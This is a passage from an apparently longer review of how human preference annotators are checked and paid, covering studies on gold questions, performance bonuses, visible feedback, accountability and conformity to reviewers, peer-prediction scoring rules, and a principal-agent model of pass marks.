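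Another possible explanation for that result is that "at least one" is a very low target, which some workers may have taken as a hint about how much work the requester wanted. A later experiment by Ho and colleagues makes this plausible. Some workers could earn a bonus for finding five mistakes, and others for finding 25% of what other workers found. The text had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were about the same, but workers with the target of five found 1.9 fewer mistakes.

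If annotators don't believe an announcement, the company has to back it up with visible consequences. If they already expect checks, the announcement is redundant, and the company should not treat annotators it didn't tell as an unaudited group. The guarantee experiment favours the second explanation, that workers already expect checks, for Mechanical Turk. Contractors with a manager and a job to lose probably expect them even more.

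Telling people that their judgments matter to others has a similarly weak record. In *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024) asked 3,999 people in Britain to rate the scientific validity of a single Facebook-style post. They converted the ratings to an accuracy score from 1 to 6, on which random answers would average 3.5. The control group scored 3.87. People told that later participants would see and rely on their rating scored 3.95, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People told that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly, and then asked "What about you?", scored 4.01, a small but significant improvement.

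Encouragement may even reduce output. In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, a large online experiment, workers who received a message of positive expectations before they started produced about 5% less than those who did not, and the quality of their work was no better.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying on results has worked better, at least on some tasks. In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues paid workers a basic $0.50 and offered some of them another $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Those workers found 1.3 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus.

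An unconditional $1 bonus for everyone had the same effect. Workers may have been grateful for the surprise, since they learned of the bonus only after accepting the job. Ho and colleagues tested this with another experiment, in which people compared 20 pairs of images and decided whether each pair was identical. Some workers were offered $1.50 from the start, and others accepted the job for $0.50 and then learned of an extra $1. Both groups did better than workers who received $0.50, and they did not differ significantly from each other, so surprise was not the reason. The researchers conclude that people work harder for a larger payment because they have more to lose if the requester rejects their work. If so, a well-paid annotator who can be dismissed for poor work already has a kind of performance pay.

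A conditional bonus still has advantages. In the image task, workers who could earn $1 for judging 80% of the pairs correctly outperformed all the other groups. In the proofreading task, the conditional bonus worked as well as the unconditional one and cost $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

The bonus also has to be large enough for workers to care about. A bonus of $0.05 made little or no difference to proofreading, but across the range tested, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. This may explain why most of the financial treatments in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues failed. According to Ho and colleagues, the four that tied pay to performance put only $0.03 at stake on top of $0.30. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a performance bonus alone changed neither quality nor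 effort, perhaps because even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment. They had no group without a bonus, so they could not have seen the difference between some bonus and none.

A more important finding for preference work is that bonuses improve results only on tasks where extra effort does. Ho and colleagues used time as a rough measure of effort. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the image task. They then tried two tasks in which people who took longer did no better.

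In the first task, 220 workers transcribed two handwritten passages. Some were offered $1 for getting 90% of the words right in one of the passages, which the researchers would compare with a gold answer, but they did not know which passage it would be. Workers did about equally well with and without the offer. The control group was already 95% accurate, so there was little room to improve, although the bonus may have raised accuracy on the harder passage from 92.3% to 93.5%.

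In the second, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. Those who could earn a bonus knew that the researchers would check five of their ten clips against gold answers. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but none of the three bonus schemes made a significant difference. The workers probably couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

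Both of these were overt checks that used hidden gold questions and tied pay to the results, much like the scheme that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend for preference annotation, and neither clearly improved the work. Responsiveness to effort may explain the difference, but the evidence is a correlation across four tasks, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Still, their advice is easy to follow. They suggest running a small pilot at a flat rate, plotting time against quality, and considering a bonus only if slower workers do better. A preference project could do this with comparisons that have a verifiable answer. An annotator choosing between two solutions to an equation can redo the algebra, so a bonus may well help. If the choice is between two competent poems, another ten minutes may not change the judgment.

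A bonus may improve accuracy without producing the kind of effort a company wants. Ronzani and colleagues offered some participants double their fee for judging the post correctly, which raised the average score from 3.87 to 4.22, more than any message did. But the share who reported using a search engine to compare sources, or looking beyond the first search results, rose by only four percentage points. Of those who could earn the bonus, 85% reported doing neither. A company that pays for correct answers to get annotators to look up factual claims should check whether they do.

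All these tasks also had answers that did not depend on the checker's taste, such as whether a word was misspelled, so a better score had to come from effort or skill. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about criterion shift. In the coffee-machine example, a bonus for agreeing with the cautious reviewer would cost the more careful annotators money and reward careless ones who adopted the reviewer's taste. A bonus for agreement makes sense on items where careful people reach the same answer for reasons the company can defend. On other items, it gives annotators a financial reason not to report what they think.

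### Showing workers their results

Visible gold goes further than an announcement, since workers see their errors as they work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared it with four other ways to improve crowdwork. Workers drew a box around every face in a photograph, which could contain one to 14 faces. The researchers scored each face by dividing the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box by the total area the two covered. A perfect box scored 100% and a missed face scored zero.

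In the baseline condition, workers earned one rate for photographs with up to seven faces and a higher rate for photographs with more. The researchers also tried paying in advance for the exact number of faces, paying a small base rate with a bonus afterwards for each correctly labelled face, splitting photographs into smaller jobs, and having workers build on each other's boxes. In the visible gold condition, about one photograph in five was a gold question, which workers could not identify until they had submitted it. They then saw their score and the correct boxes beside their own. The instructions warned that workers who did badly could not take future jobs.

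| Method | Average accuracy | Average seconds per job |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7% | 183 |
| Pay in advance for each face | 69.1% | 227 |
| Small base rate, bonus afterwards | 59.5% | 243 |
| Photograph split, faces marked by other workers | 71.7% | 614 |
| Photograph split, faces marked from the answer key | 67.5% | 558 |
| Workers build on each other's boxes | 55.6% | 164 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5% | 168 |
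| Visible gold, final version | 79.3% | 168 |

Only visible gold beat the baseline. The final version did so by 5.6 percentage points, or 7.5% of the baseline score.

Accuracy fell by 14 points in the bonus condition, which is a reason for caution about paying on results. Workers could earn as much as in the other conditions, but nearly all of their pay depended on the requester's later assessment. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers were unwilling to commit to a job with such low guaranteed pay. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, workers received the bonus on top of an ordinary wage.

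With visible gold, workers knew they were being tested, but they also learned how tightly to draw a box and which faces they tended to miss. No group experienced just one of these effects, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from workers knowing they were being tested.

Workers with visible gold spent less time on each job than the baseline group, 168 seconds against 183. This fits better with workers having learned what to look for than with their simply taking more care. However, the times were measured from accepting a job to submitting it, so they included any time spent away from the screen.

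Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried putting all the gold questions at the start. Average accuracy was 75.5%, the same as with regular gold, so an initial lesson seems to account for much of the benefit. But with all the gold at the start, quality declined as people completed more photographs, while with regular gold it held steady. Regular gold may have kept people careful by continuing to test them, or its feedback may have reminded them of the standard. The results from the 1970s observers are ambiguous in the same way, because the observers stopped getting daily scores when they stopped expecting checks.

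Other research on crowdwork suggests that feedback can help without an outside judge. In an experiment by Dow and colleagues, which Hettiachchi and colleagues cite, workers improved both when they assessed their own work and when an expert assessed it, though those with an expert revised more.

The final version of visible gold is even harder to interpret. It added a banner with the worker's running score, bonuses for reaching certain levels, and extra gold questions for anyone who failed one. It also blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low enough average, so some of the improvement may have come from removing them. Many workers in the visible gold conditions left after a few jobs, which the researchers welcome as a sign that the checks put some people off. The baseline score came from only 24 workers, who could label as many photographs as they liked, so the 1.8-point gain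 from the simpler version could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. Replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference.

A preference project that copies this design should recognize that showing annotators the "correct" choice between two decent answers teaches them the company's own preference, whereas the correct box around a face is a fact about the photograph. A criterion shift would be expected to improve scores afterwards.

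Visible gold questions are also less secure, because workers who have seen one can warn others. This need not ruin the work on other items. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who could see which items were probably gold spent more time on those and did not neglect the rest.

### When control reduces effort

So far, announcing checks has at worst made little difference, but economists have reason to expect worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran an experiment in which one person, the principal, benefited from the effort of another, the agent. Before the agent chose how much to contribute, the principal could impose a minimum. Most agents contributed less when the principal did so, even though a minimum could only have raised the contribution of a purely selfish agent, who would give as little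 as allowed. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

The agents in that experiment only stated a costly level of effort and did no actual work. Later studies, reviewed in Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (2025), suggest that the effect is real but depends heavily on the setting. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that the loss of goodwill did not always cancel the benefits of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that fewer people cut their effort online than in a laboratory. In an experiment by Schnedler and Vadovic, the effect disappeared when people regarded the control as legitimate. But Riener and Wiederhold found that even weak monitoring reduced effort when the people involved had social ties, and other research found the largest reductions among workers who had been the most motivated.

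Dorner and Fellner-Röhling then ran their own experiment with a real but dull task. In each of five 90-second rounds, 244 people, nearly all students, moved sliders to the midpoint of a line and earned money for each one they placed correctly. When control was imposed, they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on their group. For half of them, another participant decided in each round whether to impose the minimum, and for the rest, an algorithm decided at random.

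The researchers had expected control to lower performance, but it did not. Agents placed more sliders when a person imposed the minimum than when that person chose not to, while there was no difference when the algorithm imposed it. The researchers conclude that human control improves performance and automated control does not, but the evidence for that contrast is weak. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance, and the first round alone showed no effect of control. People also chose when to impose the minimum, so the rounds with and without it may have differed in other ways. The algorithm chose at random, which makes it a better test of control, and its effect was close to zero.

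In a later game, though, agents who had been under control were less likely to entrust any money to the person they had worked for. A similar loss of trust might not show up in an annotation company's agreement scores, but it could matter when the company wants annotators to report a confusing guideline or a bad gold question.

Evidence from ordinary labour markets is more reassuring. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little sign of hidden costs, and workers put in the most effort when their reward depended on what they did. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three recent meta-analyses of software that tracks workers automatically, which found no consistent improvement in performance but did find more stress.

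Together, these results make a large backlash against announced checks unlikely, particularly among online workers who expect checks anyway. Companies also have a reason to explain what their checks are for, because people seem to resent control less when they see it as legitimate.

A more practical risk is that annotators will focus on what the company says it will check. In some of the studies that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling review, monitored workers did better on whatever the employer measured and worse on everything else. If a company announces that it will grade annotators' written explanations, they may write better ones, but they could do so by spending less time on the two answers and more on finding a presentable reason for a choice they made in a hurry.

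## Choosing the standard answers without teaching annotators to copy the checker

Someone has to choose the correct answer to a gold question in advance. If one of two model responses gets the boiling point of water wrong, it hardly matters who chooses. But if both responses are competent poems, the chosen answer is just the opinion of a researcher or a senior reviewer. An annotator whose job depends on matching that opinion has a reason to predict it instead of judging which poem is better.

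The observers in the study by Romanczyk and colleagues adopted the definitions of whichever assessor they expected, apparently without any bonus for doing so. Economists have modeled what happens when money is added.

### Paying people to match a supervisor

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that reward workers according to a supervisor's opinion of their work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss wants to know some quantity X, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can work to estimate X, and more effort makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn X, the boss can reward the employee only for how close the two estimates are. This encourages effort, because an employee who gets closer to X will usually get closer to the boss's estimate as well. But the employee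 could instead put that effort into finding out the boss's estimate, which would raise the employee's pay without giving the boss any new information about X.

In a made-up example, two answers explain a tax rule, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An annotator who reads both carefully identifies the better answer 80% of the time. A hurried reviewer does so 70% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. The company pays the annotator $1 each time their choice matches the reviewer's. If the annotator reads carefully and answers honestly, they match when both people are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Guessing matches 50% of the time, so careful reading earns an extra 12 cents per item on average.

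Now suppose the annotator has a hint about the reviewer's choice, perhaps from a comment on a similar item last week, and such hints are right 75% of the time. The annotator's own reading favours Answer 1, but the hint points to Answer 2. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{reviewer picks 1}) = \frac{0.62 \times 0.25}{0.62 \times 0.25 + 0.38 \times 0.75} \approx 0.35$$

An annotator therefore earns 65 cents on average for choosing Answer 2 and 35 cents for choosing Answer 1. But Answer 1 still has a 73% chance of being better, even after accounting for the information about quality in the hint.

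| Strategy | Matches the reviewer | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Read carefully and report honestly | 62% | 80% |
| Follow the hint | 75% | 60% |

An annotator with this hint has no financial reason to read the answers, since following the hint pays better than following their own judgment whenever the two conflict. In this example, any hint that is right more than 62% of the time has the same effect.

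Prendergast concludes that workers want to conform because the firm needs to induce effort, and that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that trade-off, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honesty from the worker. But a flat bonus for every match is not such a contract, and a company would presumably have to know a lot about its annotators and reviewers to write one.

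It is easier to remove the hint. Overcoming Bias points out that the boss in the model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment. Employees who are paid for matching each other also have an incentive to find out what the others think, so the boss should keep them from comparing estimates, unless teamwork is worth more. Real bosses of yes-men tend to make their opinions known, and the post suggests this is because their own bosses take disagreement from below as a sign of incompetence. An annotation vendor whose client tracks agreement scores is in a similar position, and has a reason to tell its annotators what the client's reviewers like.

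In Prendergast's model, the supervisor rewards agreement as a sign of accuracy. Supervisors may also simply like people who agree with them. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, model a manager who exaggerates the performance of such workers when reporting to the firm. Opinions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the worker hears the manager's opinion before giving one. If w is the worker's real opinion and m the manager's, the worker does best to report

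$$\text{reported opinion} = \frac{k\,m + (1+c)\,w}{k + 1 + c}$$

Here c is the cost of the worker's effort, and k is the square of the weight of the manager's report in the worker's pay, divided by the manager's penalty for favouritism. If w = 0.8, m = 0.2 and both k and c equal 1, the worker reports 0.6. Doubling the weight of the manager's report raises k to 4, and the reported opinion falls to 0.4 if effort stays the same. A worker who misreports in this way also puts in less effort than an honest one on the same pay terms, because the model makes effort more costly when the worker misreports.

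Rusinowska and Vergopoulos compare this with an experiment by Robin and colleagues, in which workers could revise their opinions before the manager saw them. Many moved their opinions closer to the manager's, and those who had performed poorly revised more. If annotators behave the same way, those with low scores will be the most eager to learn what the reviewer likes.

### Known and unknown audiences

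Psychologists have studied the same problem as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research. Broadly, people shift towards their audience's opinion when they know it, and think harder when they don't.

The experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows this best. It asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some participants answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some of them were told that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts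 before stating their opinions, and half did so afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity, giving 1 to people who saw only one side of an issue and higher scores to those who recognised several considerations and connected them.

These are the averages for people who wrote down their thoughts first:

| Expected audience | Opinion (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) | Complexity of thoughts (1 to 7) |
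|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

Participants who knew the audience's views moved towards them, while those who didn't know reported more complex thoughts without changing their position much. The second result is close to ideal for a company that wants annotators to read carefully without shifting their criterion.

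The people who stated their opinions first showed no significant shift, although they too knew whom they would be talking to. Tetlock and colleagues had thought that people might shift automatically to avoid effort, in which case both halves should have shifted. They concluded instead that people had tried to understand the other person's perspective and worked it into their own. This suggests that conscientious annotators may also shift towards the reviewer's view, because an annotator who thinks for longer about a pair has longer to imagine what the reviewer would think of it.

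Accountability made people's thinking worse if they had already given their opinions. Their thoughts scored 1.39 for complexity when they expected an audience with unknown views, against 1.64 when they expected no audience. Those expecting an audience seem to have spent the time defending what they had already said. An explanation that an annotator writes after choosing is likely to have the same fault. A company could ask annotators to note the merits of both answers before they choose, but on this evidence it should do so only if they don't know the reviewer's preferences.

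Political opinions are easier to sway than a judgment about whether code runs, and talking to a stranger is different from doing a job, but there is also some evidence from working professionals. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability did not always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

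Hiding the reviewer's views doesn't guarantee better judgments either. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence analysts, lists studies in which accountability improved judgment and others in which it made people more easily distracted by information of little value. In a summary posted by the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher writes that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

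Annotators who know nothing about a particular reviewer can still guess what most people will say. In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, Lee (2008) found that figure-skating judges, whose own marks are reviewed, adjusted their scores to keep a certain level of agreement with the rest of the panel. Lee also found that the spread of scores depended on how the sport assessed its judges. Similar expertise could also lead judges to agree, but it would not explain why the spread varied with the assessment system. Annotation projects create a similar incentive when they remove people who often disagree with others, as the vendor for HelpSteer2 did, or dock their pay, as Shaw and colleagues did.

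Annotators may also favour answers that seem respectable. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, found that warnings meant to make survey respondents pay attention could also lead them to give more socially desirable answers. A preference annotator who reads such a warning might favour the more polite or cautious response, even without knowing what the reviewer prefers. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference comparisons.

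### What a set of gold answers teaches

Annotators who get feedback on gold questions learn the checker's answers one item at a time. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested whether workers also learn from the overall mix of gold answers. Their 255 Mechanical Turk workers labelled products from an online shop's search results as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case, for example, is "Not Matching" for the search "iphone".

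Workers had to pass a training round of 20 items, and then answered five gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones. Whenever they got one wrong, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it. Le and colleagues randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job. All five had the same instructions, pay and items to judge, but the share of gold questions with the answer "Not Matching" ranged from 8% to 84%. That share was 83% among the ordinary items used to test the workers.

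| Gold answers that were "Not Matching" | Average worker's accuracy | "Not Matching" items labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Accuracy rose as the gold questions came to resemble the ordinary items, but this doesn't mean the workers became better at the task. Someone who labelled everything "Not Matching" would have scored 83%, more than the average in any of the five groups. The workers had at least partly learned which label was common. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that they applied "Not Matching" to roughly 64% of items in the first group and 75% in the last. Changing the gold mix by 76 percentage points therefore changed the share of items they labelled "Not Matching" by about 11 points.

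Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when the gold answers were split almost evenly between "Matching" and "Not Matching". They were 85.0% accurate with the 84% mix, which almost exactly reproduced the real proportions. Le and colleagues therefore recommend an even mix. The evidence for this accuracy ranking is weaker than the evidence for the shift in labels, because only 17 to 37 workers per group passed the training, the share of "Off Topic" gold questions also varied, and the paper reports no significance test.

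A company can easily balance the labels by putting the correct answer on the left in half of the questions, but annotators can also learn from other features the correct answers share. If the longer answer wins in 80% of the gold questions, they may start to choose longer answers elsewhere, and the same can happen with headings, apologies and refusals. The company can count how often the winning gold answer has each of these features and add questions in which the answer without the feature wins. For instance, if most of its gold questions reward caution, it needs some in which one answer refuses a harmless request and the correct choice is the one that helps.

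Workers learned the mix in this experiment because they saw the correct answers. Gold questions without feedback would reveal much less, but the company would lose the benefit that Hettiachchi and colleagues found in showing people their mistakes.

### Scoring annotators without fixed answers

Another approach is to fix no answers and score annotators against each other. Paying for plain agreement would be a mistake, because annotators who all choose the left-hand answer without reading would agree every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose a rule that takes away the reward for this. It pays two workers for agreeing on an item, then subtracts the agreement one would expect from how often each of them gives each answer on other items:

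$$\text{expected reward} = P(\text{agree}) - \big[f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\big]$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of items on which the two workers choose Answer 1. If both always choose Answer 1, they agree 100% of the time, but the subtracted term is also 100%, so they earn nothing. If both guess at random, they agree half the time and again earn nothing. If both read carefully, are right 80% of the time, and the better answer is equally often on either side, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items and earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per item.

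Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form a Nash equilibrium, so no worker can gain by being the only one to behave differently. This equilibrium also pays every worker the most. That is an improvement on earlier peer-scoring rules, which often had an equilibrium where workers made little effort and were paid more than they would be for honesty.

The proof relies on two assumptions that preference annotation can easily violate. One is that a worker who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip. Suppose everyone skips the reading and picks the longer answer, which is on the left half the time. They agree on every item and the rule subtracts only 50%, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times as much as the careful readers.

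The rule also assumes that each item has a true answer, even if nobody can observe it. Suppose that 80% of annotators sincerely prefer the more detailed answer in each pair, and 20% prefer the more concise one. Someone who prefers concise answers and says so will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 20% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The same person would have an expected reward of +0.30 if they pretended to prefer detail. So on matters of taste, the rule can reward people in the minority for hiding their opinions.

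The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, was designed for questions without a true answer. Respondents give their own opinion and also predict how everyone else will answer. An opinion scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for an opinion} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

The average is a geometric mean, and respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions. If 30% of annotators prefer the concise answer but the average prediction is 20%, choosing it scores ln(1.5), or about +0.41. Choosing the detailed answer, with an actual share of 70% and a predicted share of 80%, scores about −0.13, so a minority opinion can score higher than the majority's.

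Honesty can be an equilibrium here because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who likes concise answers will usually expect more people to share that taste than someone who doesn't would. That person therefore thinks others underestimate how popular the concise answer is, and expects it to be surprisingly common.

The guarantee requires many people to answer each question, but preference projects often collect only one judgment per pair, or three to five. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, a later version works with small groups but rewards people most when they all blindly report the same thing.

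Experiments have produced mixed results. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier study by Schoenegger, which had found that the truth serum changed people's answers to questions from psychology and philosophy. They planned for 700 participants in Britain, who rated their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale. One group heard that an algorithm developed at MIT would score the truthfulness of their answers and that the highest scorers would receive a bonus. The others received either ordinary pay, the chance of an equally large bonus without the truth serum, or the prediction questions without a bonus.

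The truth serum group's answers did not differ significantly from those of people on ordinary pay. The study was large enough to detect a conventionally small effect, so any effect it missed would have to be smaller than that. There was also weak evidence that predicting others' answers changes people's own, which would be a problem if the goal is for annotators to stop thinking about what others will say. However, people on ordinary pay had little reason to lie about determinism or the nature of truth. If they were already honest, the method could not have made them much more so, and the result might be different where a reviewer's taste affects someone's income.

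A related method, the peer truth serum, pays workers for matching a colleague's answer and pays more when that answer is uncommon. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* found that the method could correct biases workers shared and increased the accuracy of their answers by up to 80%. This is encouraging for factual questions on which most people make the same mistake, but it is weaker evidence about pairs where no answer is accurate.

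None of these rules looks ready to replace gold questions in preference work. They could help with verifiable items that nobody has had time to answer in advance, as long as the company makes sure annotators can't all use the same shortcut, such as judging by length.

### Gold questions when annotators can reasonably disagree

If a company wants annotators to apply its policy, as the Cheems team did, it should put the reviewer's standard in the written instructions, with examples. Gold questions can then openly test whether annotators follow that standard. Annotators don't have to guess what the reviewer likes, and everyone can see which opinions in the data are the company's.

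If the company wants people's own preferences, its gold questions should test only whether they read the answers. For example, one answer might address a different question, ignore an explicit instruction or contain an arithmetic error. The Community Alignment team's Mediterranean cruise test checked reading in this way, without depending on taste. Subtler defects would test careful reading better, but the company should first try the questions on several people working separately and drop any on which careful readers disagree.

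Using contested pairs as gold questions would fail many careful annotators. Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer the answer the company has fixed, and annotators must get at least eight out of ten such questions right. Even if every careful annotator has the same 80% chance on each question, 32% of them will fail. With questions that careful readers get right 98% of the time, only about one in a thousand will. In practice, most of the careful annotators who fail would be people whose taste consistently differs from the majority's, so the test would remove their point of view along with the careless workers.

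Accepting several answers helps if there are more than two options. On the six-step scale used for HelpSteer3-Preference, a company might accept any rating except a strong preference for the answer with the error. When annotators only choose between two answers, accepting both leaves nothing to test. The company can instead grade the annotators' reasons, for example by checking whether an explanation describes something that is in the text. Tetlock and Mellers call this process accountability, in contrast to outcome accountability, which judges people by whether they were right. They warn that people may respond by focusing on looking rigorous. Where feasible, the company should therefore hide the annotator's choice from the reviewer who grades the explanation, or at least instruct the reviewer to pass a good reason for an unpopular choice.

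Filtering can also remove minority opinions that annotators gave honestly. If three people slightly prefer one answer and two strongly prefer the other, a filter that keeps only the three closest ratings, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, drops the two dissenting ratings and makes the preference look unanimous. That may be acceptable in a dataset meant to capture broad agreement, but someone studying disagreement would need all five ratings.

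Showing annotators the same pair twice, some days apart, is a fairer way to check judgments of taste, because people with minority views can pass by giving the same answer both times. It still isn't neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the least consistent annotators can reverse majority verdicts. Some of those excluded may be careless, but others may be undecided about a hard question, and a company that treats both as noise will make its annotators look more certain than they are.

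## Setting the number of checks and the size of the bonus

Once a company has its gold questions, it has to decide how many to mix in, how many an annotator must get right, and how much passing is worth. Suppose that a batch contains 20 hidden gold questions and the company pays a $5 bonus for at least 17 correct answers. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

| Annotator's accuracy | Chance of passing | Expected value of one more percentage point |
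|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | under 1 cent |
| 70% | 11% | 9 cents |
| 80% | 41% | 22 cents |
| 85% | 65% | 24 cents |
| 90% | 87% | 18 cents |
| 95% | 98% | 5 cents |

An annotator who improves from 70% to 90% is 76 percentage points more likely to pass, which is worth $3.80 on average. The bonus therefore repays the extra effort only if the annotator values that effort at less than about $3.80. The last column shows that the bonus mostly motivates people near the pass mark. Someone who is guessing gains almost nothing from a small improvement, and someone at 95% can ease off a little and still expect nearly the same bonus.

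### How annotators respond to the pass mark

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse bonuses of this kind with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer (the principal) can't see how hard a worker (the agent) tries. The company announces its terms, and the annotator then chooses a commitment level. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of checked items.
- θ is the annotator's commitment level, which the company can't observe.
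- θ̂ is the company's estimate of θ, the value that makes the annotator's n checked answers most probable.
- τ is the pass mark. The test result Ψ is 1 if θ̂ is at least τ, and 0 otherwise.
- W₀ is the base pay and W_b is the bonus for passing.
- G(w) is how much the annotator values a payment of w, and E(θ) is the cost of the effort.

In the example, 17 correct answers out of 20 correspond to θ̂ = 0.7, because accuracy on a clear two-answer question is (1 + θ)/2. The annotator chooses θ to maximise

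$$P(\Psi=1)\,G(W_0+W_b) + P(\Psi=0)\,G(W_0) - E(\theta)$$

The company has a target θ*, the level it would pay for if it could see effort directly. According to the main theorem, the company can choose a pass mark and payments that lead the annotator to work at exactly θ*, with

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Psi) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\right)$$

In the worst case, no pass-or-fail bonus can beat this rate. Since Ψ is either 0 or 1, its variance is the chance of passing times the chance of failing. When failure is rare, the variance is roughly the chance that an annotator who works exactly as the company wants still misses the bonus. This chance falls slowly as checks are added, and going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the rate by only a little more than half.

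The fall is much slower than the exponential one that ordinary statistics would suggest, because annotators adjust their effort. If effort stayed the same, extra checks would quickly separate someone clearly above the pass mark from someone below it. But as the test becomes more precise, annotators who are comfortably above the mark can relax without much risk, so they move down towards it.

The proof shows this most clearly when each check gives a score that is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. If the annotator values money at face value, effort settles where one more unit brings in as much expected pay as it costs:

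$$W_b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta)$$

Solving for θ − τ gives a margin above the pass mark that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n).

The gold-question example works the same way. Suppose guessing takes an annotator no effort, and each percentage point of accuracy above 50% takes 10 cents' worth of effort over the batch. The bonus stays at $5 and the pass mark at 85%.

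| Gold questions | Accuracy the annotator chooses | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if accuracy had stayed at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 91% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 88% | 1.0% | practically zero |

More checks make the test fairer, but here they also reduce accuracy, so a company that adds checks should reconsider its pass mark. In the version with 100 questions, raising the pass mark from 85 to 90 increases the chosen accuracy from 91% to 95%, while doubling the bonus to $10 increases it by only about one point.

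A higher pass mark also risks making annotators give up. Even with 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, an annotator whose effort costs 12 cents a point would do better to guess. Their best option above the pass mark, about 92% accuracy, would cost $5.09 in effort and earn only $4.70 on average. So a small difference in the cost of effort can lead one annotator to work carefully and another to answer at random, and a company that sets one pass mark for everyone won't know which annotators are doing which.

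### Doubtful assumptions

Some of the model's assumptions are reasonable, such as that each further improvement in accuracy takes more effort than the last. The model also assumes that annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra for the chance of losing the bonus through bad luck. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose earlier paper proves the same rate for simpler checks, note that the company wouldn't have to pay this extra amount if annotators cared only about average pay.

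It is less plausible that annotators know how their effort affects their chance of passing, or that the company knows how burdensome they find that effort. Few real annotators could calculate the tables above, though after a few batches annotators might learn roughly where the pass mark is.

In the model, each annotator also has a single commitment level for the whole batch. Real annotators get tired, and they may react to results along the way. If a company uses visible gold with a pass mark of 17 out of 20, an annotator who sees that they have made a fourth mistake knows they have lost the bonus and has no further financial reason to be careful.

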